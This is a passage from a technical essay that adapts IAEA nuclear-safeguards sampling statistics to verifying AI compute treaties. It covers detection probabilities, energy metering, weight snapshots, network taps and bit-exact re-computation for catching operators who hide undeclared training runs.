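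A *nested plan* gives many items a cheap test and a few items a precise one. Krieger and colleagues' plan for spent-fuel ponds is nested and combines a scanner with two viewing instruments. The IAEA has approved the viewing instruments only for gross defects, to confirm that spent fuel is present. The IAEA's 1982 manual likewise uses attributes tests for large defects and variables tests for medium ones. *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a presentation from Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls combining tests in this way "multiple method sampling".

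Suppose that a laboratory can examine only 130 accelerators and always recognises tampering, so κ = 1. Inspectors also check 200 other accelerators electronically, with κ = 0.5. A given defect is in the laboratory group with probability 130/100,008 and in the electronic group with probability 200/100,008, where half of the defects escape. The chance of catching it is (130 + 0.5 × 200)/100,008, or 230/100,008, so two electronic checks are worth one laboratory examination. With 1,000 defects, the chance of missing them all is

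(1 − 230/100,008)^1,000 ≈ 0.10

and the plan has about a 90 per cent chance of detection. The two groups must not overlap. If the laboratory took its 130 from among the 200, the chance would fall to 81 per cent (own arithmetic).

Laboratory examinations are worth the extra time because inspectors do not know whether the electronic check's misses are independent. If they are, 260 more electronic checks take minutes and give the same 90 per cent as 130 laboratory examinations, which take one inspector about seven weeks at Shavit's assumed rate. The next table compares five plans under three assumptions about the electronic check, again with 1,000 defects (own arithmetic).

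| Plan | Misses half of all defects at random | Even chance that it misses all of them | Misses all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 electronic checks | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Electronic census | almost 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 200 electronic checks, 130 in the laboratory | 90% | 85% | 73% |
| Electronic census, 130 in the laboratory | almost 100% | 86% | 73% |
| 231 in the laboratory | 90% | 90% | 90% |

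An operator who knows the plan will choose the tampering that the electronic check is most likely to miss, so the right-hand column matters most. A treaty meant to achieve 90 per cent detection against a capable state should set the laboratory sample at 231 examinations, as though there were no electronic reports. Against companies without such skills, 130 may be enough. The census is worth adding in either case because it costs little and catches careless operators, including those who forgot an update.

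One false report from an accelerator that passed the electronic check means the operator can defeat the check, so the other 100,007 reports prove very little. Inspectors should then stop counting the census as evidence and enlarge the laboratory sample.

### Finding out what κ is

The values of 0.5 and 0.1 above, and the value of 1 for the laboratory, are illustrations. Shavit remarks that most tampering is nearly impossible to hide, which implies a value close to 1 for a close physical examination. But this judgement is about hardware in general, and a sampling plan needs a rate for a particular examination of a particular accelerator. NVIDIA's documentation describes each check as passing or failing and gives no rate at which a check misses tampering.

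Engineers who inspect metal for cracks have a standard way to measure their equivalent of κ, the *probability of detection*. *Review of Literature for Model Assisted Probability of Detection* (Meyer, Lareau et al., 2014) describes it as a measure of how well an examination performs. In the simplest experiment, examiners inspect parts with cracks of known size and record a hit or a miss for each.

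Inspectors could do the same with accelerators. One team of specialists alters some of them and mixes them with untouched ones. A second team examines them all without knowing which ones were altered or how many. The share of altered accelerators that the second team identifies is an estimate of κ.

The number of planted defects limits how precisely the trial can estimate κ. If the examiners find all of 29 planted defects, κ is at least 0.9 with 95 per cent confidence, since a test with a lower κ would find all 29 less than one time in 20. If they find 20 out of 40, the best estimate is 0.5, but κ could be as low as about 0.36. A cautious inspectorate would use the lower figure and check about 640 accelerators instead of 461 (own arithmetic).

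The untouched accelerators show how often the examiners raise a false alarm. If they wrongly flag one untouched accelerator in 100, then 130 examinations at an honest facility have a 73 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation (own arithmetic). A second laboratory would have to confirm any finding before the inspectorate acted on it.

The planted defects also need to vary in difficulty. AFGROW, which publishes software and guidance on crack growth, explains that a hit-or-miss trial provides little information if the cracks are so large that examiners always find them or so small that they always miss them. In its example, only cracks between about 6 and 10 thousandths of an inch deep help to estimate the probability of detection. Similarly, if the specialists made only crude changes, the trial would produce a κ near 1 even if the test often missed careful tampering.

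The accelerator trial is harder to design than a trial for detecting cracks because operators may deliberately hide tampering. Its result holds only for the methods that the specialists thought of, and an operator may know others. The specialists would need as much time and equipment as the most capable state that the treaty covers, and the inspectorate would have to repeat the trial for each new generation of accelerators. The parties would also have to decide who may read the results, because a list of the planted defects that examiners missed would show operators how to tamper without being detected.

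## When does measuring tell more than a yes-or-no check?

An accelerator can be in the right slot, with the right serial number and genuine firmware, and still spend a tenth of each day running a model that the operator never declared. The hardware is sound, so it passes any yes-or-no check. To find the undeclared work, inspectors have to measure how much the accelerator did and compare that with the declaration.

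### Gross, partial and bias defects

A run of 10^26 FLOP in a year takes the work of 1,057 of the imaginary facility's accelerators. The operator can obtain that work in three ways, which match the IAEA's three kinds of defect. It can remove 1,057 accelerators (gross defects). It can leave everything in place and use 10,570 accelerators for a tenth of the time (partial defects). Or it can use every accelerator for about 15 minutes a day, just over 1 per cent of its time (bias defects).

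The IAEA uses a different instrument to look for each kind of shortfall. Its 1982 manual gives the example of tipping a container to feel whether it weighs roughly what it should, which might reveal that more than half the contents are gone. For a crude instrument that gives a number, the manual suggests assuming that it misses any shortfall smaller than four times its typical error, so an instrument with a 5 per cent error is assumed to miss shortfalls below 20 per cent. To stay below 20 per cent, an operator has to spread the run over at least 5,285 accelerators. Inspectors who then measure 44 accelerators with a better instrument have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one that was used for the run (own arithmetic).

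If the operator takes a little from every accelerator, every accelerator in the sample is a defect, and the inspectors' difficulty is recognising it as one.

### How far below the declaration is too far?

Instruments are never exact, so the IAEA flags an item only if its reading is more than three standard deviations below the declared value. The standard deviation, written δ and given here as a share of the value, is the typical size of the measurement error. If δ is 5 per cent, the IAEA flags readings more than 15 per cent below the declared value, and a correctly declared item gives such a reading about once in 740 measurements.

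Now let f be the share of an item that is missing. The readings then centre on 1 − f of the declared value, with a standard deviation of (1 − f)δ, while the limit stays at 1 − 3δ. The chance that a reading falls below the limit is the identification probability, for which Bevill and colleagues give the formula:

identification probability = 1 − Φ((3δ − f) / ((1 − f)δ))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed (bell-shaped) error is less than z standard deviations above its average. With δ at 5 per cent, inspectors recognise a 10 per cent shortfall 13 per cent of the time, a 15 per cent shortfall half the time and a 20 per cent shortfall 89 per cent of the time. They recognise a 1 per cent shortfall only 0.23 per cent of the time, barely more often than they flag an honest item (own arithmetic).

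An operator could also declare too little, for example by under-reporting energy use. The formula then uses 1 + f instead of 1 − f, because the true value is larger and the readings spread more widely. Inspectors then detect a 10 per cent excess 18 per cent of the time and a 20 per cent excess 80 per cent of the time.

Inspectors usually compare their own measurement with the operator's, and both contain errors. In *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty* (2016), Burr, Krieger and colleagues combine the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. They report that, in the IAEA's experience, the inspector's error sometimes exceeds 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, the limit is 60 per cent below the declaration, and an inspector learns little more from a measurement than from a yes-or-no check.

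### How thinly would an operator spread the run?

The IAEA's model assumes that the operator takes the same amount from each of r items, so the fraction taken from each, f, is the goal quantity divided by the product of r and the declared content of one item. If the diversion is spread over more items, inspectors are more likely to select a defective one, but each defect is harder to recognise. Bevill and colleagues therefore calculate the detection probability for many values of r and report the lowest, assuming the diverter will choose that value of r.

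The table does this for a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that inspectors measure the year's declared work on 218 accelerators, with an independent error of 5 per cent on each (own arithmetic).

| Share of time taken from each | Accelerators used | Chance of recognising one | Chance of detecting the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,057 | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 2,114 | 100% | 99% |
| 20% | 5,285 | 89% | almost 100% |
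| 10% | 10,570 | 13% | 95% |
| 5% | 21,140 | 1.8% | 56% |
| 2% | 52,850 | 0.4% | 37% |
| 1.06% | 100,008 | 0.2% | 41% |

An operator who halves the time taken from each accelerator is easier to catch, because inspectors still recognise every defect and there are twice as many of them. Below about 10 per cent of each accelerator's time, spreading the run starts to help the operator. The hardest run to detect takes about 2 per cent from roughly half the accelerators. Even the 37 per cent chance of detection in that row overstates how well the inspectors would do, since 218 readings at an honest facility raise at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. If the measurement error were 1 per cent instead of 5, inspectors would have at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run however the operator spread it.

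The worst case can also lie at the other extreme. Bevill and colleagues describe an enrichment plant, with invented but realistic figures, where inspectors measure 44 of 500 cylinders of enriched uranium using instruments with errors of 15, 2 and 0.1 per cent. The diverter does best by taking almost all of the goal quantity from one of these 500 cylinders and the rest from cylinders of depleted uranium. That one cylinder has only an 8.8 per cent chance of being among the 44 measured, and the plan's overall chance of detection is 11 per cent. A nested plan should therefore be judged by its chance of detection at the worst r.

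The model's assumptions are also open to question. In *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021), researchers from the IAEA, two US national laboratories and the University of Massachusetts simulated diversions in which the amount taken varied from item to item. They reported "significant complexity" in how well partial-defect measurements work in such cases. They also measured research-reactor fuel elements while removing the plates one by one, and used those readings instead of the bell curve. Inspectors could calibrate a test for accelerators similarly, by running known amounts of undeclared work on some of them.

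### Adding up the differences

A shortfall too small to see in one measurement may be visible in the average of many. The IAEA's *D statistic* takes the difference between the declared and the measured value for each item in the sample, averages these differences and multiplies by the number of items in the stratum:

D = N × (sum of declared − measured values) / n

D estimates how much is missing from the whole stratum. The IAEA raises an alarm if D is more than about three standard errors above zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the error in D.

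In an example from the IAEA's 1982 manual, a shipper and a receiver both measured 22 cylinders holding about 2,116 pounds of uranium-235. The receiver found 3.48 pounds more than the shipper had recorded. The standard error was 3.82 pounds, so the difference was unremarkable.

Suppose the operator of the imaginary facility takes 1 per cent of the time of all 100,008 accelerators, and inspectors measure 2,300 of them with a 5 per cent error. Individual measurements would reveal little, because about five would fall below the limit, compared with three if the operator took nothing. But the average difference has a standard error of 5 per cent divided by the square root of 2,300, or 0.104 per cent, and a 1 per cent shortfall is 9.6 times as large. D is about 1,000 accelerator-years with a standard error of 104, and about 460 measurements would be enough for a 90 per cent chance of an alarm (own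 arithmetic).

This works only if the errors are random, so that high readings cancel low ones. A *systematic error* is the same in every measurement, for example because the inspectors calibrated all their instruments against one faulty standard. Averaging does not reduce it. The next table shows how the same 2,300 measurements perform when the instruments also share a systematic error (own arithmetic).

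| Typical size of the shared error | Standard error of D, in accelerator-years | 1% shortfall, in standard errors | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 104 | 9.6 | almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 226 | 4.4 | 92% |
| 0.5% | 511 | 2.0 | 15% |
| 1% | 1,006 | 1.0 | 2% |

With a shared error of 1 per cent, inspectors cannot tell whether the shortfall is real or comes from a badly calibrated instrument. More measurements hardly help. If the shared error is 0.5 per cent, measuring all 100,008 accelerators raises the chance of an alarm from 15 to 16 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of an alarm, the shared error has to be below about 0.23 per cent. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth as much time, so the shared error has to be below about 0.025 per cent for the same chance.

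Nuclear chemists do work at that level. The manual's cylinder example assumes shared errors of 0.01 to 0.08 per cent for each step of weighing and analysis. Even with errors this small, nearly all the uncertainty comes from errors shared by several cylinders, and the separate weighing errors contribute less than half a per cent of the variance.

Inspectors can reduce shared errors by using several independently calibrated instruments. In another of the manual's examples, dividing the samples from a uranium fuel plant among several laboratories instead of one cut the variance from laboratory errors by about half. If inspectors at the imaginary facility divided the 2,300 measurements equally among four sets of instruments, each with its own 0.5 per cent error, the chance of an alarm would rise from 15 to 76 per cent (own arithmetic).

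Inspectors also need to know how large the shared error is, and they cannot learn this from one visit because all its readings may be off by the same amount. The IAEA estimates it from how much the average difference varied between earlier inspections. Burr and colleagues found that two visits with two measurements each were too few for a usable estimate, and considered three to five visits with ten measurements each realistic. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to run the D test for some years before trusting the alarm limit.

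The IAEA still bases its sampling plans on checking items one at a time, according to Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) in *The effectiveness of sampling plans*. They studied whether inspectors could take smaller samples if the plans also used the D test, which is better at detecting bias defects.

### What could inspectors measure?

Energy is the obvious quantity to measure, because accelerators already report the power they draw. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the built-in sensors of more than 70 NVIDIA processors against an external meter. They found an error of about 5 per cent, or some 30 watts on an accelerator that draws 700, whereas NVIDIA claimed an accuracy of ±5 watts. On the A100 and H100, the sensor also measures power for only a quarter of the running time. Repeated runs of the same program on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200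 watts.

Gaps like these matter less over a long period, and inspectors would want totals for a month or a year. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained 500 image-recognition models on an H100 and compared the built-in readings with those of a calibrated meter. The correlation between the two was 0.99 over complete training runs but only 0.64 for single passes through the training data. Much of the single-pass discrepancy came from NVIDIA's command-line tool, which took too few samples in 39 per cent of the passes. Reading the underlying software library directly raised the single-pass correlation to 0.99.

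A sensor can correlate closely with the meter and still be inaccurate, though. One that always read 10 per cent low would correlate perfectly and ruin the D test. The 5 per cent error that Yang and colleagues found would mostly average out over 2,300 accelerators if each sensor is off by its own fixed amount, but not if the error comes from a design they all share.

Operators can also tamper with the sensors. Newer accelerators measure current through small resistors on the circuit board, and Yang and colleagues describe hobbyists short-circuiting these resistors to make a graphics card draw more power than its limit allows. An inspectorate would therefore do better to install its own meters. The meter Kocher and colleagues used is accurate to 0.07 per cent plus 0.04 per cent of its measuring range, probably good enough to catch a 1 per cent shortfall, but it measures the whole server. In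 their machine, the sensors in the processors, memory and accelerators did not account for 783 watts when it was idle and 941 watts under a stress test. A widely used program for estimating a server's energy use was wrong by up to 10.3 per cent. Calibration cut this to 8.9 per cent, or to 6.6 per cent when they also estimated the load in advance.

Inspectors can also measure energy through heat. The IAEA measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water at some research reactors to work out how much power they really produced. This can reveal that an operator has used the reactor to make undeclared nuclear material. Inspectors could take the same measurements on a rack's liquid cooling, which removes most of the heat in Lenovo's version. The rest leaves through the air, so they would need to measure or estimate it separately.

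*PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that manufacturers' interfaces usually return averaged power readings at a low sampling rate. This does little harm to a yearly energy total, but the averaging would make it harder for inspectors to recognise a workload from rapid changes in its power use.

Accelerator-hours are easier to measure exactly because clocks are very accurate, but an hour of undeclared work counts the same as an hour of declared work. Inspectors can learn more about the kind of work from memory use and network traffic. A training run spread over many accelerators requires them to exchange large amounts of data at nearly every step, whereas accelerators that each answer queries alone exchange little, so heavy traffic in a hall declared for answering queries would be suspicious. Some large models need several accelerators even to answer a query, however, so inspectors would first have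 to learn how much traffic correctly declared halls produce and how much it varies.

### When nothing goes missing

Measurement can show that a tenth of the plutonium in a container is missing. Plutonium is conserved, apart from small and predictable nuclear losses, so the stock at the start plus receipts minus shipments should equal the stock at the end. Computation leaves no stock to measure. An accelerator that spent a tenth of its time on undeclared work has run for just as many hours as if all its work had been declared, and may have used just as much energy.

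Accelerator-hours can be added up, since each accelerator has 24 a day and the operator can account for them as declared jobs, repairs and idle time. The IAEA distinguishes two ways of hiding a diversion from such an account, and both have a counterpart here. One is to leave the records unaltered and keep the loss small enough for measurement error to explain. In a data centre, downtime could hide the loss in the same way. If accelerators are out of service 0.5 per cent of the time, as in the University of Illinois system, the lost hours come to about half of what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs (own arithmetic).

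The other way is to falsify the records by entering undeclared hours under a declared job. The D statistic is meant to catch this for nuclear material, but for accelerators it works only if the two jobs give different readings. The models that Kocher and colleagues trained drew between 146 and 305 watts on a single H100. If an operator declares a job at 146 watts and secretly runs one at 305 watts for a tenth of the time, total energy rises by 10.9 per cent. A measurement with a 5 per cent error detects that excess 23 per cent of the time (own arithmetic). If both jobs draw the same power, the total does not change, and no meter, however accurate, will reveal the switch.

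Workloads also vary far more than cans of plutonium do, so the IAEA's assumption of equal items, which Norman and colleagues examined, fits them badly. Inspectors can remove most of the problem by comparing each accelerator with its own declared figure instead of the average. Some of it remains when errors grow with the size of the value. In an example by Burr and colleagues, where the true values varied by 50 per cent, the standard error of D was 15 per cent larger than a simpler model predicted.

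Measuring energy or heat works best on accelerators that the operator declares idle, spare or under repair, because their declared use is close to zero and even a poor meter can show that one is working. For accelerators declared busy, inspectors need to know how much computation the declared job required, perhaps by re-running part of it. The operator chooses the job and can describe it as less efficient than it was. To catch a 1 per cent shortfall across the facility, any error shared by all the inspectors' estimates would have to be no larger than about 0.23 per cent. After a year of failures and restarts, even an honest operator might not know its own figure that precisely.

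## How can inspectors sample what the accelerators were computing?

Power readings cannot distinguish between two jobs that draw the same power, so inspectors who want to know what a busy accelerator was doing need a record of the computation itself. Unlike a chip's serial number, which lasts for years, a workload is gone once the next one starts, so the record must be saved at the time. Otherwise, inspectors who arrive in March will find nothing in an accelerator's memory that shows what it computed in February.

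To check what the accelerators were computing, inspectors sample periods of an accelerator's time, such as hours, instead of whole accelerators. In a 30-day month, the imaginary facility has 100,008 × 720, or about 72 million, accelerator-hours. An hour is a defect if the accelerator did anything other than the declared work during it. To sample hours, inspectors need a record of each one that the operator cannot change afterwards, and a test to distinguish false records from true ones.

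### Random snapshots of the weights

In Shavit's scheme, the accelerators take the first sample themselves. Large models do not fit into one accelerator's memory, so developers split the weights into shards, one per accelerator. Training changes the weights at every step, so a copy of one shard depends on all the training up to that point.

At random moments, the firmware logs a fingerprint of the accelerator's shard. The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that practically no other data would produce. If the moments were predictable, the operator could load harmless weights just before each one. The firmware also copies the shard itself to the operator's storage. The hash stays in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server that the inspectors trust. It acts as a *commitment*, because if the operator later produces a different shard, that shard's hash will not match the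 logged one.

A shard is a list of millions or billions of numbers, and inspectors cannot tell from it alone what the model was for. The operator therefore also keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order and regular copies of all the weights, called checkpoints. For every hash that inspectors find, the operator must supply a transcript that leads to the matching shard. Inspectors then re-run a few segments of the training. They start from one checkpoint, train on the listed data and check whether the resulting weights are close to the next checkpoint. They cannot demand an exact match, because hardware noise makes even identical training runs diverge.

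Shavit's method adapts *proof of learning*, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021 as a way to prove who trained a model. Other researchers have since found ways to fool the original version. An operator hiding a forbidden run also has the advantage of knowing the true transcript, and may be willing to spend more computation on a fake than the run itself took. Shavit leaves a secure method as an open problem but suggests some defences. Operators could be required to start every run from random weights generated from a short seed, so that they cannot pass off one long run as several short ones. They could also be required to commit to their data and settings before training, when nobody yet knows which shards the firmware will capture. Committing in advance does not work for reinforcement learning that generates much of its data during training.

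Random sampling is a poor way to choose which segments to re-run. An operator could cut a stretch of forbidden training out of a transcript and present the checkpoints on either side as neighbours. If the resulting transcript has 10,000 segments, only one is false, and inspectors who re-run 230 at random have a 2.3 per cent chance of picking it (own arithmetic). Shavit suggests that operators might disclose how far apart successive checkpoints are, which would help inspectors decide where to look.

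### How many accelerators to inspect

To calculate how many logs to read, Shavit starts with the number of accelerators a run needs, H/(aT), where H is the run's size in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP one accelerator performs per day, and T is the run's length in days. If the operator owns C accelerators, the probability that a randomly chosen one was used in the run is H/(aTC).

The accelerator must also have logged a snapshot. If it takes f snapshots a day on average, at random moments, the chance that it takes none in Tₘ days is e^(−fTₘ). Tₘ is the time between inspections. Each pick therefore finds incriminating evidence with probability

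q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ))

If inspectors check s accelerators at each visit, they find nothing on that visit with probability (1 − q)^s. A run of T days covers T/Tₘ visits, so the chance of finding nothing in all of them is (1 − q)^(sT/Tₘ). Setting this equal to 1 − p, where p is the detection probability the inspectors want, and taking logarithms gives Shavit's formula:

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) × Tₘ/T

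The formula treats the picks as independent, as if inspectors could choose the same accelerator twice. For 1,000 defects in the imaginary facility and perfect logs, it gives a sample size of 230, compared with 231 from the IAEA's approximation and 229 from the exact calculation.

The table gives Shavit's results for an operator with 100,000 H100s, a 90 per cent chance of detection and one snapshot every ten days. GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM are language models from 2020 to 2022, and the last three rows are projections.

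| Training run | Size (FLOP) | H100s needed for a year | Accelerators to inspect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 19 | 13,300 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | more than the operator has |

The figure of 771 can be checked by hand. The run takes 114,583 H100-days, equivalent to 314 H100s running for a year, which is 0.314 per cent of the operator's stock. With monthly inspections, 95 per cent of these accelerators have logged a snapshot, so q is 0.95 × 0.314 per cent, or 0.298 per cent. The sample size, ln(0.1)/ln(1 − q), is therefore 771 accelerators, or about 64 a month.

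The caption to Shavit's table gives T as 30 days, but the figures can be reproduced only with T at 365 days and 30 days between inspections. If both were 30 days, the Chinchilla-280B row would read 758, and the Chinchilla-1T row would read 45 instead of 60 (own arithmetic).

As with the year-long run of 10^26 FLOP, the chance of detection therefore reaches 90 per cent only after a year of monthly visits. After six visits it is 68 per cent.

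### Fewer accelerators for longer, or more for less time

An operator gains little by stretching a run out over fewer accelerators, and Shavit works out how little. If the run lasts k times as long, the chance of detection becomes

1 − (1 − b/k)^(ks)

where b is the share of the accelerators that the original run would have used. Suppose that an operator uses a fifth of its accelerators for a month and the monthly sample is just large enough to give a 90 per cent chance of detection. Spreading the run over a year would lower that chance only to about 87.5 per cent (own arithmetic). Shavit tried runs up to 100 times as long and always found a reduction of less than 5 per cent.

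The operator might also do the opposite and use many accelerators so briefly that most of them never take a snapshot. This makes detection more likely, because the same total accelerator-time produces the same expected number of snapshots, spread over more accelerators. For example, about 950 of 1,000 accelerators running for 30 days would take at least one snapshot, compared with about 2,850 of 30,000 running for one day (own arithmetic).

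### Sampling hours instead of accelerators

Reading logs stored on chips still requires physically inspecting every accelerator in the sample. A newer approach keeps the records outside the accelerators. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes network taps, which are simple devices on the cables that connect a group of accelerators to the outside. A group of accelerators that answer queries could be as small as a few hundred.

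A tap on the cable hashes all the data that passes through and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator stores the data and records which job each part belongs to. Later, inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data. Trusted machines check the data against the hashes and repeat the computation to see whether it gives the recorded result. As with the attestation reports, the inspectors must receive the hashes before the random selection, so that the operator has to make every record convincing.

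If the operator secretly uses 1,000 accelerators for a month, that use accounts for 720,000 of the 72 million accelerator-hours, or 1 per cent. Inspectors then need to sample about 230 accelerator-hours for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one false record. If the secret use lasts only one day, it accounts for 24,000 accelerator-hours, and inspectors need to sample about 6,900 for the same chance. The table shows how the required sample size depends on the total time misused (own arithmetic).

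| Misuse within a 30-day month | Accelerator-hours misused | Hours to re-compute for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accelerators for 30 days | 720,000 | 230 |
| 10,000 accelerators for 3 days | 720,000 | 230 |
| All 100,008 accelerators for 7.2 hours | 720,000 | 230 |
| 1,000 accelerators for 1 day | 24,000 | 6,900 |
| 100 accelerators for 1 day | 2,400 | 69,000 |

Spreading the work thinly does not help the operator evade random sampling. Meters performed poorly against an operator who took 15 minutes a day from every accelerator to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. In that case about one minute in 95 is misused, and inspectors who re-compute 217 random minutes over the year have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one misused minute, provided that its record is false or missing.

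Inspectors could also re-compute the whole month for 230 accelerators, which would give the same 90 per cent chance of exposing the misuse that lasted one day. But they would have to repeat about 166,000 hours of work instead of 6,900, because the hours of one accelerator resemble one another much as the accelerators in a rack do. Repeating 6,900 hours would occupy four racks like the facility's own for a day. Sampling smaller units reduces the work further. If the misuse lasts for whole minutes, 6,900 sampled minutes give the same chance as 6,900 sampled hours and take 115 hours to repeat (own arithmetic).

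Training is harder to divide into such pieces than answering queries is. Accelerators in a training run constantly exchange data, so inspectors can re-compute a minute of one accelerator's work only if they also have the data it received from the others. Cankaya expects monitoring training to require either a tapped group as large as the whole cluster or taps on the very fast links inside it.

### Can inspectors recognise a false record?

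Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hawkeye* that an auditor who repeats a correct computation may not get a result that matches bit for bit. Accelerators round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and how many queries the accelerator handles together. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt through the same model gave 80 different answers, even though the software was set to choose the most likely word every time.

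One response is to measure how far a record deviates from the re-computation and allow for normal noise. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) did this in *DiFR* for three language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, but anyone who knows the random seed can repeat the choice. When the re-computation used the same seed, over 98 per cent of tokens matched the original run.

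The researchers then deliberately introduced errors, such as storing the model's weights with only 4 bits each, as a provider might do to save money. From 300 tokens of output, their test distinguished this shortcut from honest runs with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. When the provider also saved compressed copies of the model's internal values, two tokens were enough. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

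When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs of the largest model on two generations of accelerator, their standard test could no longer reliably detect the two smallest errors, one of which was a slight change in how randomly the model chose its words. Using the same hardware and software for both runs solved this, and so did combining the scores differently. One honest software package deviated as much as the lower-precision memory did, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison. Inspectors and operators would have to agree beforehand which software counts as honest.

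A false alarm rate of 1 per cent per record is too high, as it was for laboratory examinations. Keeping the overall rate for 230 records at the IAEA's 1 per cent would require a test that wrongly flags only about one record in 23,000 (own arithmetic). Inspectors could get closer to that by using more tokens from each record or by retesting every flagged record.

The other response is to reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran widely used software without changing its settings and found that results matched to the last bit whenever runs used the same accelerator model, weights, software versions, batch size (the number of queries processed together) and division of work between accelerators. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

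Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so an operator could make its records repeatable by logging it at each step. Inspectors would not need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of NVIDIA accelerators. In one test, it exactly reproduced 71 million intermediate values of a small language model.

If such results hold more widely, the test becomes a yes-or-no check with almost no false alarms. So far they cover only NVIDIA accelerators. Tests of the imitation program used four older types and a 4-billion-parameter model, although Cankaya has also prepared a profile for Blackwell, the generation in the imaginary facility. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parts for each token and which most leading developers now use. The experiments also did not cover training, where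 some software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Alternatives with a fixed order exist, and Cankaya says developers of leading models already prefer them.

Checking a model's answers to queries looks likely to take a manageable amount of computing. Cankaya considers an auditor who reruns 3,200 randomly chosen answers a day from a model with 100 billion active parameters. If the operator has falsified one record in a thousand, the auditor has a 96 per cent chance each day of picking at least one falsified record. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server processors, but imitating the accelerators' rounding probably multiplies the work by at least ten.

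### Work that leaves no record

These experiments show that inspectors can recognise a false answer, but an operator may give only true answers while also running undeclared work. If it adds a hidden query to a batch of declared ones, the batch size changes, and the rounding of the declared answers may change too. Cankaya proposes using this change to detect hidden queries. In the experiments, however, some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results. When the software processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference, so this method would not have revealed extra queries. Some newer software deliberately removes the effect, so an agreement could require operators to use software whose rounding does depend on batch size.

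The taps cannot detect work that stays inside the tapped group, such as a hidden training run, but the operator would eventually have to get the finished model out. The operator might try to send data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically reduce such channels to less than a few kilobits per second, but not to zero. At 1 kilobit per second, a 100-gigabyte model would take about 25 years to send (own arithmetic). Someone could still carry it out on a storage device, so inspectors would also have to control who and what leaves the building.

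Inspectors could check for hidden computation by asking the operator to fill an accelerator's memory with random data and then requesting random parts of it. If the answers come back fast enough, the memory has no room for anything else. Clearing the fast memory of a whole group would take tens of minutes, and clearing its drives would take hours. Nobody has shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's over the network.

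Scher and Thiergart would instead limit the connections between groups of accelerators. In their example, 128 accelerators have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which can carry the text of queries and answers but not the data that accelerators exchange in training. This would confine any hidden training to small groups, regardless of the records.

Some accelerators may have no usable records. Shavit notes that scientists use the same hardware for tasks such as climate modelling, and that nobody has a simple way to tell such a job from training. The firmware must also identify which part of the memory holds the weights, which varies between programs. Shavit would at first exempt some accelerators, so the guarantee would cover only those the operator allows inspectors to monitor. At the imaginary facility, exempting 1 per cent would leave out 1,000 accelerators,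 almost enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

Inspectors should treat an hour without a record as a defect unless a meter confirms that the accelerator was idle. If they skipped such hours, the operator could hide forbidden work by losing the records of it.

### Keeping the operator's secrets

To repeat a computation, the trusted machines need the model's weights and the users' queries, which the operator will not want to hand over to a rival state. Shavit suggests a neutral cluster that both sides trust, cut off from the outside world. It would receive the operator's data, check them against the hashes, repeat the work and report only whether the operator had passed. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

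Cankaya also doubts that two rival states could ever trust the same chip, and proposes that each trust only its own. At least three small clusters inside the operator's building would repeat the computation, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. They would release a result only if they all agreed. If there were no problems, the result might be only the hashes that the inspectors had asked about.

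A cluster built by the inspectors' side might still leak data. It could reveal one bit by deliberately causing a fault, since the inspectors would notice that no result had come out. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

A *zero-knowledge proof* would avoid the problem, because it lets the operator prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Such proofs are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Even at that speed, 100 accelerators could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's answers were false. A model 100 times as large would need ten times as many accelerators for the same result. Reproducing an accelerator's rounding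 inside such a proof is still an open problem.

### Is one false record enough?

A mismatch may mean that the operator cheated, but it can also come from a memory error or a bug in the inspectors' software. Cankaya argues that the system will stop deterring cheating if inspectors dismiss mismatches as malfunctions, but that the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every bug as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and to agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches, but does not say what that procedure should be.

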